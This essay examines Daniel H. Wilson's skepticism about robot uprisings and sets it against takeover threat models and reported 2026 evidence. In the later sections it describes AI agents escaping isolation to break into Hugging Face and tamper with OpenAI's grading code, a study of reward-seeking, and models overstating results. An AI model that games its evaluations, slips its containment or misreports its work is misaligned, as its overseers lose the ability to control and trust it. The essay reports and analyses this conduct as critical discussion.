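# Daniel H. Wilson on whether fears of a robot uprising are realistic

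## Wilson's work and the line he draws between robot stories and forecasts

Daniel H. Wilson (born 1978) is an American roboticist turned novelist, best known for *Robopocalypse* (2011), a thriller in which everyday machines attack their owners. He is a Cherokee citizen, grew up in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and holds a doctorate in robotics from Carnegie Mellon University. Since 2005 interviewers have asked him whether machines could rise up, and he has nearly always said no. He has spent twenty years writing about an uprising he doubts will happen, so he has had to explain which parts he means seriously.

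In Lightspeed's *Daniel H. Wilson*, a 2011 interview, Wilson described his thesis on "smart" homes that monitor elderly occupants over time, so that someone knows when they have stopped coping and need help. His research had nothing to do with war. Gerson (2005), writing for the university, reported that he planned a career in industrial research. In graduate school he also wrote *How to Survive a Robot Uprising*, a mock survival manual published in November 2005, with chapters on car chases with unmanned vehicles and on spotting a robot that mimics a human. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Imagining the Future* (2026), the page for a podcast episode with him, Wilson defended his thesis one day and left on a book tour the next.

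Wilson then turned to novels. In *Robopocalypse*, an artificial intelligence (AI) named Archos R-14 seizes control of the world's robots and starts a war. DreamWorks wanted the film rights for Steven Spielberg when Wilson had written only about a hundred pages, and the film was still in development in late 2023. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wilson, Daniel H* also lists a sequel, *Robogenesis* (2014), and *Amped* (2012), about people persecuted for their ability-enhancing implants. His latest novel, *Hole in the Sky* (2025), has no robot war. In Uncanny Magazine's *Daniel H. Wilson*, he described it as a Native first-contact story set at the Spiro Mounds in Oklahoma, where a Cherokee father, a NASA astrophysicist and a government agent meet a non-human intelligence.

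### Terms

In *Mr. Roboto*, a 2006 Willamette Week interview, Wilson loosely defined a robot as a mechanical artifact that can sense, think and act in the real world, then immediately wondered whether a fire alarm counted.

A *robot uprising* is a story or scenario in which machines decide to turn on humanity. That decision separates an uprising from a malfunction, a distinction Wilson was already making in 2006. A *rogue AI* is an AI system that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend and resists correction. It need not have a body or hate anyone. *Misuse* occurs when people deliberately do harm with a machine that works.

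Wilson's early interviews predate the chatbot era and rely on older terms. A *superintelligence* is an AI better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. The *singularity* is a predicted point at which AI improves itself so fast that it far exceeds human ability. *Friendly AI* is an older name for research on making a future superintelligence safe for people. The newer terms are *large language model*, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text (the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT), and *AI agent*, a system that uses tools and computers to carry out a task over many steps.

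### What the stories are for

The 2005 book began as a complaint about the movies. Nobody at Carnegie Mellon seemed to be trying to build a robot that would destroy the world, Wilson recalled in Newcomer Pod's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023), and he found the gap between the lab and the screen funny. So he decided to take the screen version at its word. He went to the people who built robot legs and asked how to trip a robot, then put the same sort of question to the people who built sensors, and wrote up the answers. He told Willamette Week that he did it "specifically to make fun of Hollywood". (Paramount optioned the book anyway, with Mike Myers attached.)

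He described the same book more soberly to Lightspeed, as a "painless delivery method" for knowledge about robotics. For example, his standard tip to go for the sensors first is a joke, but it also teaches readers that a robot's sensors are usually its most exposed parts and that it struggles to function without them.

This explanation fits the manual much better than the novels. Wilson told Newcomer Pod that he wrote *Robopocalypse* after looking at how militaries were weaponizing robots, and that he didn't write it tongue-in-cheek. He said that even then he never came to believe in the uprising. Writing about killer robots let him think about what makes people human.

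Wilson does take seriously how a robot would behave, as his comments on the *Terminator* films show. He loves all of them, but he told Lightspeed that he can't get over the Terminators throwing their prey across the room. He argued that a machine that strong, with the goal of killing someone, would pick the person up and crush them. Throwing them lets it stalk over slowly again, a convention from slasher films. He approved of a scene in which the humans switch on factory machinery to confuse the robot. He thought decoys would work because robots are bad at context. A robot that sees a round object flying at it may not know about bowling alleys and birthday parties, so to be safe it has to treat every balloon as a bowling ball.

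In 2023, Wilson objected that Skynet, the AI behind the nuclear war in the same films, has no reason for wanting everybody dead, and that no writer could get away with a human villain so simple. But he also said that if somebody simply programmed a computer with a goal that crude, the result would be "fairly realistic," as boring scenarios usually are.

Wilson told Lightspeed that he had tried to write Archos from the robot's perspective, without the human narcissism of assuming that any AI would be obsessed with either destroying people or copying them. Archos notices that life is rare and full of information, and begins to preserve some of it. It also wants machines to live beside humans as equals, and concludes from the history of rights movements that humans will concede this only after a fight.

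The notes to *The Robot Apocalypse*, a 2014 episode of the MonsterTalk podcast, paraphrase a blunter explanation, that Wilson gave Archos malevolent intent to create the most dread. In this account, an animal attack is frightening and a malfunction is gruesome, but horror needs something that has chosen to harm you. Both explanations can be true, since a villain with complicated aims can still be there to scare the reader. But going to war for a seat at the table is a very human thing for a machine to do, whatever perspective Wilson was aiming for.

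The catastrophe Wilson finds more realistic comes from *A Boy and His Bot* (2011), his novel for younger readers. A robot exists only to paint happy faces. Its safety constraints fail, it copies itself, and it ends up painting happy faces on every corpse on every planet. It does this without malice. The scenario resembles the paper-clip maximizer, a well-known thought experiment in which a machine whose only objective is making paper clips gets rid of the humans in its way. The hosts of Newcomer Pod had discussed that experiment before Wilson came on. Wilson had known the pattern since he was a kid. He told Willamette Week that a childhood favorite, *Sea of Glass*, had affected his research, and that he liked its big benevolent machine, which maximizes happiness but kills everybody in the end.

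A scenario can be "more realistic than Archos" without being likely, but the comparison shows fairly precisely what Wilson objects to. He treats the machine's malice as a dramatic invention. As a roboticist, he doesn't object in the same way to a machine that kills everyone for mundane reasons.

### What the fear stands for

If the uprising isn't coming, the popularity of the story needs some other explanation, and Wilson has offered two.

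The older one is dependence. In a 2011 Q&A, partly reprinted in the blogger Marshal Zeringue's *Daniel H. Wilson*, Wilson said that the uprising embodies people's real fear, their near total reliance on technology for survival. Billions of people are alive because of an infrastructure that earlier generations cobbled together, and they would be in trouble if it vanished, let alone if it turned on them. This helps explain the choice of weapons in *Robopocalypse*. Wilson told Lightspeed that there aren't enough missiles to kill everybody, so the attack comes through familiar things like cars and telephones.

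Three years later, in GamesRadar+'s *The Robots Are Taking Over!*, an interview for the magazine SFX, he was asked about the odds of a machine takeover and said that "machines have already taken over". He was restating his 2011 point in darker terms, though the quote alone sounds like a change of mind. He described a takeover in which machines decide nothing, but humanity can't survive without its technology and will meet each new problem with more and smarter machines.

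The second explanation is colonization. In 2023 Wilson told Newcomer Pod that robots and aliens in popular fiction do exactly what colonizers did to Indigenous people. They turn up with superior technology, kill, take the resources, wreck the culture and dominate people's bodies. A society with that origin, he thinks, has the fear baked in. He made the same case about aliens in Nautilus' *Can Embracing the Unknown Save Us From Dystopia?* (2025) and in Scientific American's *Daniel H. Wilson on Finding a Native Take on Traditional Alien Invasion*. *Hole in the Sky* is his attempt at a different plot: the soldier wants to destroy the unknown, the scientist wants to take it apart and use it, and the Cherokee father lives alongside it. All of them turn out to be necessary. (He was careful to tell Scientific American that there is no such thing as a single Native point of view.)

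This is good criticism, and it does change how one sees the pod people of *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. But it is weak evidence about machines, because tracing a fear to its source doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. The colonization reading might even support the fear. Societies with better technology did repeatedly ruin societies with worse, and someone who expects a superintelligence could cite that as precedent. Wilson could answer that the colonizers had human appetites, which would return the argument to the question of machines' motives.

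Wilson introduced the colonization idea in 2023, twelve years after *Robopocalypse*, as something he had been thinking about "lately". So it is a better guide to *Hole in the Sky* than to what he meant by Archos.

### Devices and motives

Wilson has not been consistent about whether science fiction predicts anything. According to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's abstract for his April 2013 lecture, *Sci-fi Destroys the Future, Science Builds It*, stories and inventions influence each other. In 2014 he told SFX that science fiction "not only predicts the future, but it changes things", because it has inspired or terrified the people who build and buy technology. In 2023 he said prediction was not "necessarily" its purpose, but later in the same conversation he said of the technology in *Robopocalypse* that "it's all come true", and joked that Spielberg ought to film the book before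 it became a historical documentary. In 2025 he told Nautilus that he wasn't trying to predict the future "anymore", which implies that he once was. In 2026 Carnegie Mellon University billed its conversation with him as partly about science fiction as an "early-warning system".

Most of this is consistent if the forecast is only about devices. Wilson looked at what the labs were building and projected it five or ten years ahead. He had ridden in a driverless car at Carnegie Mellon and worn an exoskeleton at Berkeley Bionics, and his old classmates were running robot companies and driving Mars rovers.

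Wilson adds the motive afterwards. In The World (2014), he called his raw material "nightmare fuel" and gave the example of EATR, a real robot that forages for plants. Because it had military funding, the press decided that it would eat corpses off the battlefield. That claim was false, but a novelist can use it along with the real robot. Wilson takes the singularity that wakes Archos up even less seriously. He told Newcomer Pod that you have to have one in pop culture, and that it's "kind of like ticking the box".

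The device forecasts in *Robopocalypse* were decent, but not all of them have come true. Wilson's own examples of successes were autonomous vehicles and phone assistants that behave much like ChatGPT, and the novel's faked phone calls from relatives also count. But in the same interview he admitted that he had expected driverless cars to be in much wider use by then. He blamed the public's reaction to deaths, saying that the technology is usually easy to predict but people are not. The novel also has humanoid butlers walking the streets, but in October 2025 Wilson was still telling Nautilus that people were going to start seeing humanoid robots in public.

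Conversation is the most awkward case for Wilson, because his fiction was closer to what happened than his forecast was. In 2011, the year he published a novel with talking assistants, he told Lightspeed it wasn't clear that a machine would ever communicate with a person as another person would. By 2023 he was calling the first real exchange with a chatbot a watershed moment.

Wilson also misjudged Isaac Asimov, whose stories feature a robot psychologist. He used to think this was the dumbest idea ever, since people program robots and don't counsel them. Then it turned out that engineers couldn't make sense of the internal weights of neural networks, and that anyone who wanted to trick a chatbot had to use psychology. "Bravo, Asimov," he told Newcomer Pod. This admission ought to lower confidence in the line he draws, because both misjudgments were about machine minds (his record on wheels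 and legs is better), and so is the question of whether a machine could come to have a motive.

Wilson had to apply this line for readers who wanted accuracy when he did *threat forecasting* for Blue Horizons, a US Air Force program. Threat forecasting means writing realistic scenarios of how an enemy might use a technology. His fullest account of the work is in Scientific American. The program pairs a science-fiction author with an analyst who has secret clearance and briefs the author on technologies that concern the Air Force. The author then writes a scenario that should be fun to read and correct in its military and technical details. As Wilson explained the theory to Newcomer Pod, generals receive many dry white papers, and a story about a person on the receiving end of a technology stays with them. He said the military would prefer not to outsource the job to "hippies like me", so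 it also trains its own people to write these scenarios.

In these scenarios, he told Nautilus, people use the technology in bad ways. What would have been a robot uprising in a novel becomes deliberate human misuse of the same devices. That fits his stated view of what is realistic, but the assignment also encouraged it. A program built to anticipate enemies would probably have asked any author for human villains, even one who feared an AI like Archos.

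## Why Wilson doubts that machines will turn on people, and the case against him

Wilson's stated reasons for not fearing an AI like Archos go back to the publicity for *Robopocalypse* in 2011. They rest on two premises, and he seldom says which he is using. The first is that nobody will build a superintelligence soon, and the second is that a machine, however clever, would have no reason to want people dead. Either premise could be false while the other is true. Somebody could unplug a weak machine with a terrible goal, but a superintelligence with nothing against people could still be very dangerous if it had no use for them.

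### What he has said since 2011

Wilson's firmest denial is also the one he argues least. In the May 2011 Q&A that Zeringue partly reprinted, he gave his "professional opinion" that robots won't rise up and slaughter humankind, added "Isn't that comforting?" and went straight on to what the fear represents. He accepted that machines can think. Asked whether they might do so someday, he said they already did, in cars and bomb detectors, and called this "absolutely wonderful". He found it sinister, though, that thinking is also the only thing that makes a human useful.

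In an interview for the Geek's Guide to the Galaxy podcast, which Lightspeed printed the same year, the hosts asked Wilson why he wasn't worried and whether he knew of the Singularity Institute, a group trying to draw attention to the problem. He knew of it, but said he wasn't expecting the singularity any time soon, and that "automatically precludes a lot of that stuff". He called the friendly AI project grandiose. He found it interesting as philosophy but didn't think people should give it "too much practical thought", and he preferred the more immediate problem of making ordinary robots safe. Wilson argues only about timing here, and gives no reason to think a superintelligence would be harmless once it arrived.

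The second premise underlies his complaint, in the same interview, that it is human narcissism to assume any AI would be obsessed with us. *We Can't Win Against Technology, We Are Technology!* (Danaylov, 2012) shows the premise more clearly a year later, listing "why superhuman AI will not be preoccupied with exterminating humanity" among the topics of a podcast with Wilson. That wording presupposes superhuman AI and denies only that it would be motivated to exterminate people.

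Wilson came closest to explaining his denial that machines will turn on people in an undated interview with Roell, *The best books on Robotics*. He was praising Roger Zelazny's short story "For a Breath I Tarry", in which machines go on building cities and purifying water long after the last human has died. He said that misery and happiness are human constructs, and that the humans' deaths don't matter to a machine with "a totally different value system", or to a rat whose rat friends are all doing great. This is a lovely reading of the story but poor reassurance, because a machine that doesn't care whether people are dead has no reason to spare them.

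By 2014 he also had an argument for the first premise. According to the MonsterTalk notes, he objected to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's version of the singularity, in which superintelligence arises spontaneously from raw computing power. Wilson argued that brains solve problems elegantly under tight constraints, not by brute force, and that adding computing power doesn't obviously produce consciousness, any more than filling a larger library makes it sentient. But a machine may not need to be conscious to be dangerous, since, as one of the hosts of Newcomer Pod remarked years later, nuclear weapons aren't conscious either.

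According to the same notes, Wilson conceded that a deliberate, long and well-funded research effort could gradually approach something like general AI, but he didn't think this would happen spontaneously, secretly or dramatically. AI companies went on to make roughly the kind of effort he described, though with more secrecy and drama than he expected.

In October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, Wilson applied the same argument to chatbots on Newcomer Pod. He had studied machine learning when people still called it data mining, and he remembered many rival ways to mimic intelligence. He credited the later success of neural networks to faster processors and plentiful data, which had brute-forced some simple, well-known algorithms into "intelligentish" behavior. He saw no amazing breakthrough behind it, though he granted that others would argue. He thought more of the same would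 produce a more convincing ChatGPT, regurgitating the internet in a very smart way, but that it was a "dead end" as a route to the singularity.

Wilson's history is defensible, but his forecast doesn't follow from it. An algorithm's age is little help in predicting what it could do with a thousand times the computing power. Wilson said that people in the field hadn't expected an old algorithm to get this good just by running on more processors. Since the method had already surprised him once, he had less reason to be confident about its limits.

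Wilson hasn't withdrawn the forecast since. When Nautilus asked in October 2025 for his biggest apocalyptic concerns, he talked about surveillance and profiteering and didn't mention rogue AI. In August 2026, Carnegie Mellon University summarized his view of current AI as "both exciting and alarming". The tone is very different from that of 2011, but the view is compatible with either premise.

### Happy faces and paper clips

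The parable in *A Boy and His Bot*, about a robot built only to paint happy faces, weakens the second premise more than most of Wilson's critics do. The MonsterTalk notes describe the robot as a well-designed system doing what it was designed to do, without limit.

No number of happy faces is enough to meet the robot's goal. Its safety constraints are the only part of it that reflects anything else its makers cared about, such as people staying alive. When those constraints fail, the robot still paints perfectly. It copies itself because two robots can paint more faces than one, and the copies require materials. Anyone who tries to switch the robots off is reducing the number of faces, so dealing with such people becomes part of the job. The robot can come to treat a corpse as another surface to paint without disliking anyone or even knowing what death is.

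The middle steps (copying itself, gathering materials and staying switched on) would help a machine with almost any goal, not just painting. That is why people who fear rogue AI don't worry much about which goal it will have.

The paper-clip maximizer gets rid of people because they are obstacles. The hosts of Newcomer Pod compare it to the plot of *I, Robot*, in which machines that must protect people notice that people kill each other and decide to enslave them. The goal is flawed from the start in both stories. Wilson, a roboticist, tells a slightly more hopeful one, in which somebody foresaw trouble and built in constraints that later broke. Better constraints might have saved everybody, but they would have to hold even though the machine could paint more faces without them.

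Wilson's other concession, that a computer with a crude instruction to kill everybody would be "fairly realistic", concerns a different danger, misuse, in which a person picks the goal and the machine obeys. Philip K. Dick's story "Second Variety" falls somewhere in between, because people choose the goal but nobody chooses the method. Wilson told Roell that from a roboticist's perspective killing people is "just a problem like any other", one that a machine can learn to solve optimally. In Dick's story, people build simple landmines that learn to camouflage themselves and later to imitate humans, because that works best.

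For anyone who accepts the happy-face parable, the second premise offers little reassurance, because the painter needs no motive against people to do harm. Real paint robots are harmless because none can copy itself across the planets while humanity tries to stop it. So Wilson's calm depends almost entirely on his first premise, that nothing so capable is on the way.

### The sparrows and the owl

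Newcomer Pod had opened that 2023 episode with a fable from *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A flock of sparrows, worn out by nest-building, decides that an owl could help them build nests, look after the old and the young, and watch for the cat. Pastus, an elder, sends the flock to look for an owl egg. A sparrow named Scronkfinkle asks whether they shouldn't first learn how to tame owls. Pastus replies that taming an owl sounds extremely difficult, so they should start with the egg. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming. They find it as difficult as Pastus said, especially with no owl to practice on, but they keep trying, afraid that the others will return with an egg before they have worked out how.

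The fable is about which work should come first, and its point doesn't depend on when the egg is found. If taming an owl takes longer than finding an egg, it is too late to start once somebody has the egg. This is a serious reply to Wilson's 2011 answer, because "not soon" justifies waiting only if the safety work will be quick. The fable also contains the best defense of Wilson. The sparrows who stayed behind had no owl to practice on, and the friendly AI researchers of 2011 had no system much like the ones they worried about, so some of the practical thought he advised against might well have been wasted.

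One of the hosts objected that Bostrom had built his conclusion into the story, since an owl is bigger and stronger than sparrows. He preferred to ask separately whether people can build an AI smarter than themselves, whether it would want to kill them, and whether it would find a way. Wilson answers the first two questions with his two premises. On the third, one host argued that many groups will build such systems, and that 999 good ones don't help if a single bad one can destroy the world. His argument assumes the good ones can't stop the bad one, and he admitted he might be taking the point too far. Eric Newcomer doubted that any AI would go from "zero to God". It would still need computing power and human cooperation, and he thought people were more likely to notice that it had stopped obeying them.

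Paul Christiano gave a more specific version of the case for worry at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, as humans do today, and a person who wanted to stop them would be about as effective as one individual trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if people couldn't keep the environment habitable. This definition doesn't require AI systems to hate people, so Christiano's forecast could come true even if Wilson's second premise is correct.

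Christiano is hard to dismiss as an outsider. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits him with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgments of their answers, and notes that he recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking as a private citizen. In 2023 Wilson had doubted that the AI companies talking about a pause were afraid of a singularity at all. Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his lower estimate for an actual takeover in that period. Both figures are one expert's judgments, not the results of a formula, but the gap between them shows that he doesn't think building such a system would automatically lead to a takeover.

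His argument, as Field (2026) explains it in *'Sock puppets'*, is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and the models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosted the lectures, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. According to Patel, Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will find the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving, which means relying on the same systems that need to be controlled.

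### Aims nobody intended

Behavior resembling the grading problem had already spread beyond a test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored, more than stealing the answers. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents then built on the others' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, where they changed evaluation settings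 and retrieved private grading code.

This has much in common with the happy-face robot. The agents pursued something narrow, the isolation meant to contain them failed, and they harmed an outside company without any apparent ill will. But the evaluation was a test of hacking, so breaking into things was already their task, and the aim METR identified went no further than the test. That aim was unintended, which is one of the two things that make an AI rogue. The other is resistance to correction, for which there is less evidence. Tampering with an evaluation is a step in that direction, though a smaller one than fighting a shutdown.

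One incident also can't show whether the interest in scoring came from training or from an odd setup. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested the training explanation in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another, then tested which side it took. The later versions sided more with the grader, so reinforcement learning, at least in this run, pushed the model toward pleasing whatever scores it. The result shows a tendency in training, but it doesn't show how often a finished product would act on it, because the study covered one run of an older model and the researchers had planted the conflicting beliefs.

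None of this evidence refutes Wilson's point about malice, since neither METR nor Højmark and colleagues found a machine that wanted people dead. They did find that a trained system can pick up an aim its makers never chose, which was the part of his parable that most needed evidence.

### How far the dead end has gone

The 2023 forecast has held up worst on capability. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

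A new mathematical proof refuted the charge of regurgitation in the same month. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach at first but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". No one had written this proof down before, so Claude can't have read it on the internet.

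Wilson's prediction can be partly defended. It was about giving chatbots more data and processing power, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works well where a computer can check the answer. Without it, scaling up the chatbots of 2023 might have disappointed, as he expected. But reinforcement learning was also decades old by then, and Wilson had dismissed the approach of putting a lot of computing power behind an old algorithm.

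Because the models depend on checkable answers, they still do poorly on some tasks where answers are hard to check. Newsroom America reports that in the same METR update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. On this evidence, the public models of late 2026 are not superintelligent, so Wilson's 2011 forecast of "not anytime soon" has held for fifteen years.

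Whether it holds much longer depends on how far AI can speed up its own development, the mechanism behind the singularity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes its central estimate: capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI is probably responsible for most of the speedup. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. (So much for Wilson's expectation that the work wouldn't be secret.)

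Forecasters reacted strongly anyway. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. A few months earlier, the most bullish of them gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Their new date relies on METR's estimate, so it shouldn't count as independent evidence.

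*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, provides evidence for the other side. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol got 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 got 2%. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method. These results are about the best current support for Wilson's first premise, because runaway self-improvement would presumably need new methods as well as faster engineering. They are less reassuring about his second, since the first two models overstated their results in their write-ups.

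METR and Epoch could both be right if AI is doubling the pace of a lab where humans still supply most of the ideas. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take roughly this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability.

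This is a stronger reason for calm than Wilson's, because it doesn't depend on the technology stalling. It applies best to effects that depend on customers, managers and regulators. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could do so without any organization adopting them first, and if the danger comes from systems already running inside a lab, slow adoption outside it offers much less protection.

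## Robot safety as a problem of product design

Wilson told Lightspeed in 2011 that friendly AI didn't deserve much practical thought, but that building tools that don't hurt people did. He called this a concrete, near-term problem, which engineers "have solved for all sorts of consumer products for years". His own example suggests that those solutions will be of limited use for robots.

### The razor and the humanoid

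A razor is dangerous, but its designer knows that people will use it in a bathroom to shave their faces, so the designer can list what might go wrong and plan for it. Wilson contrasted the razor with a humanoid robot walking down a street. The robot has many jobs, chooses its own actions and encounters whatever is on the street, so its makers can't plan for every dangerous situation.

One way around this is to limit the robot's environment. Wilson told Roell that early AI researchers did well at board games because the rules gave the machine a perfect model of everything that could happen, and that they hadn't realized how noisy the real world is. Factory robots also worked in a limited environment. The old arms replayed their instructions blindly and would weld a worker's face if it was in the way, so they were safe only if everybody stayed out of reach. Newer arms have sensors and make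 some decisions themselves. That makes them safer to stand beside, but engineers have to check the arms' decisions as well as their movements.

Nobody can shrink a street like that, and the people on it misbehave. In *Robopocalypse*, children spray-paint a military android and hit it with rocks. Wilson told Lightspeed that people would also try to steal a robot butler, cut in front of it in line or shove it out of an elevator they didn't want to share. He compared the butler to a toaster because a company can't sell either one if it might accidentally burn or kill somebody. Unlike a toaster company, though, the butler's maker also has to plan for hostile strangers.

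He also worried that children who grow up abusing lifelike robot dogs might get a skewed idea of ethics and lose some of their empathy. He offered no evidence for this, and it is an unusual safety problem because the robot doesn't malfunction. Twelve years later, he told Newcomer Pod that he says please and thank you to his voice assistant to set an example for his children and himself, though he is sure that robots don't care. He suspected that people who get used to snapping at machines are ruder to baristas.

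Wilson also asked in 2011 whom to blame when an autonomous machine does something bad, and left the question open.

### Toasters and social media

In 2023, Eric Newcomer asked Wilson whether the threat was more likely to come from robots or from pure software. Wilson replied that he saw a "product design issue" with three versions: hardware, software, and the two combined.

Wilson thinks hardware is the easy case. People already live with some risk from machines (his garbage disposal could take his hand off), and designers know how to keep it low. If a toaster electrocutes people, everyone can see where the danger is. Harm from software is harder to trace because it usually happens through a person's actions. For example, a chatbot may lead someone to violence by telling them what they want to hear.

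Wilson's example was social media, where he said it takes a while to "connect those dots". A shock from a toaster is immediate and easy to trace. Harm from an app may build up over years in a teenager who has other troubles, while a friend uses the same app and is fine. Showing that the app caused the harm takes statistics, the company's internal documents and, in practice, a lawsuit.

Wilson was referring to the lawsuit that Seattle's public schools filed in January 2023 against the companies behind TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and Snapchat over students' mental health. The Associated Press (2023) compared the case to earlier ones against the tobacco, opioid and gun industries. Wilson also compared it to the tobacco cases, but he treated it as fact that the social media companies knew of the harm, when this was still an allegation.

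Later lawsuits support the comparison. More than 200 school districts had sued social media companies within a year, according to *School District Lawsuits Against Social Media Companies Are Piling Up* (Prothero, 2024). By February 2026, when a federal judge refused to dismiss a Kentucky district's claims, there were more than 1,000 similar suits, according to *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). In August, Meta settled with 52 states and territories for $17 billion. Several attorneys general ranked the settlement among the largest state consumer protection settlements ever, aside from those with Big Tobacco, according to *3 things districts need to know about the $17B Meta social media* (Arundel, 2026).

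The schools are still waiting for most of their money. According to Claims Journal's *YouTube Finalizing Multibillion-Dollar Settlement With Schools Over Social Media Addiction Claims* (2026), YouTube has agreed in principle to pay thousands of districts around $3 billion, provided a majority of them sign on. All four companies had already paid the Kentucky district a combined $27 million to avoid what would have been the first federal trial of a school's claim. The next case, a Tucson, Arizona, district's claim against Meta, TikTok and Snap, should go to trial in February 2027.

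Almost four years after Seattle sued, no federal jury has decided whether these products harmed a school district's students, and a settlement doesn't decide it either. But in an individual case, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman by designing their services to be addictive. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge let the verdict stand in June, and Law360 puts the award at $6 million. Wilson was right that it takes a long time to link a product to the harm it causes. He was also right to call the problem one of design, since the Meta settlement changes the product as well as costing the company money. For example, it limits teenagers' scrolling to two hours a day.

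### The car forecast

Wilson gave a self-driving car that crashes as an example of hardware and software combined. He said the courts were still working out who is at fault in such a crash. He had expected the public to be more relaxed about these crashes, because people kill each other with cars all the time and he assumed they would judge the robots against that record. Instead, he said, "one person gets killed and humans freak out". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration counted 40,901 deaths on American roads in 2023, the year of the interview.

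A week after the episode came out, for example, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. A human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived. General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year. But the regulators also accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging, so squeamishness about robots doesn't fully explain these decisions.

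Some of the alarm was also reasonable. Robotaxis had driven very few miles by then, so comparing their handful of deaths with 40,000 made them look much safer than anyone had shown them to be. A software fault is also present in every car that runs the software, whereas a drunk driver is only one bad driver.

People have since become more tolerant, at least in the cities that have the cars, and Wilson's forecast now looks more early than wrong. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, said in February 2026 that it had given 15 million rides in 2025 and was giving more than 400,000 a week. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries.

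A Waymo recall complicates the razor comparison, though. In December 2025 the company recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because some of them had driven past stopped school buses. Wilson had worried about dangers that no designer could list, but this one was foreseeable, since every American driver's handbook covers stopped school buses.

### Certifying a black box

The machinery inside such a car makes that kind of mistake hard to rule out. Wilson himself calls neural networks black boxes. He compared them to the "positronic" brains in Asimov's stories, which come out of the factory finished, so that nobody can go back and change them. That is awkward for someone who wants to treat robots as consumer products. An engineer whose toaster gives shocks can find the bad wire, move it and explain why the new toaster is safe. An engineer with a faulty network mostly has to train it some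 more and test it again. (Researchers can now trace some of what a network computes, but not well enough to check it like wiring.)

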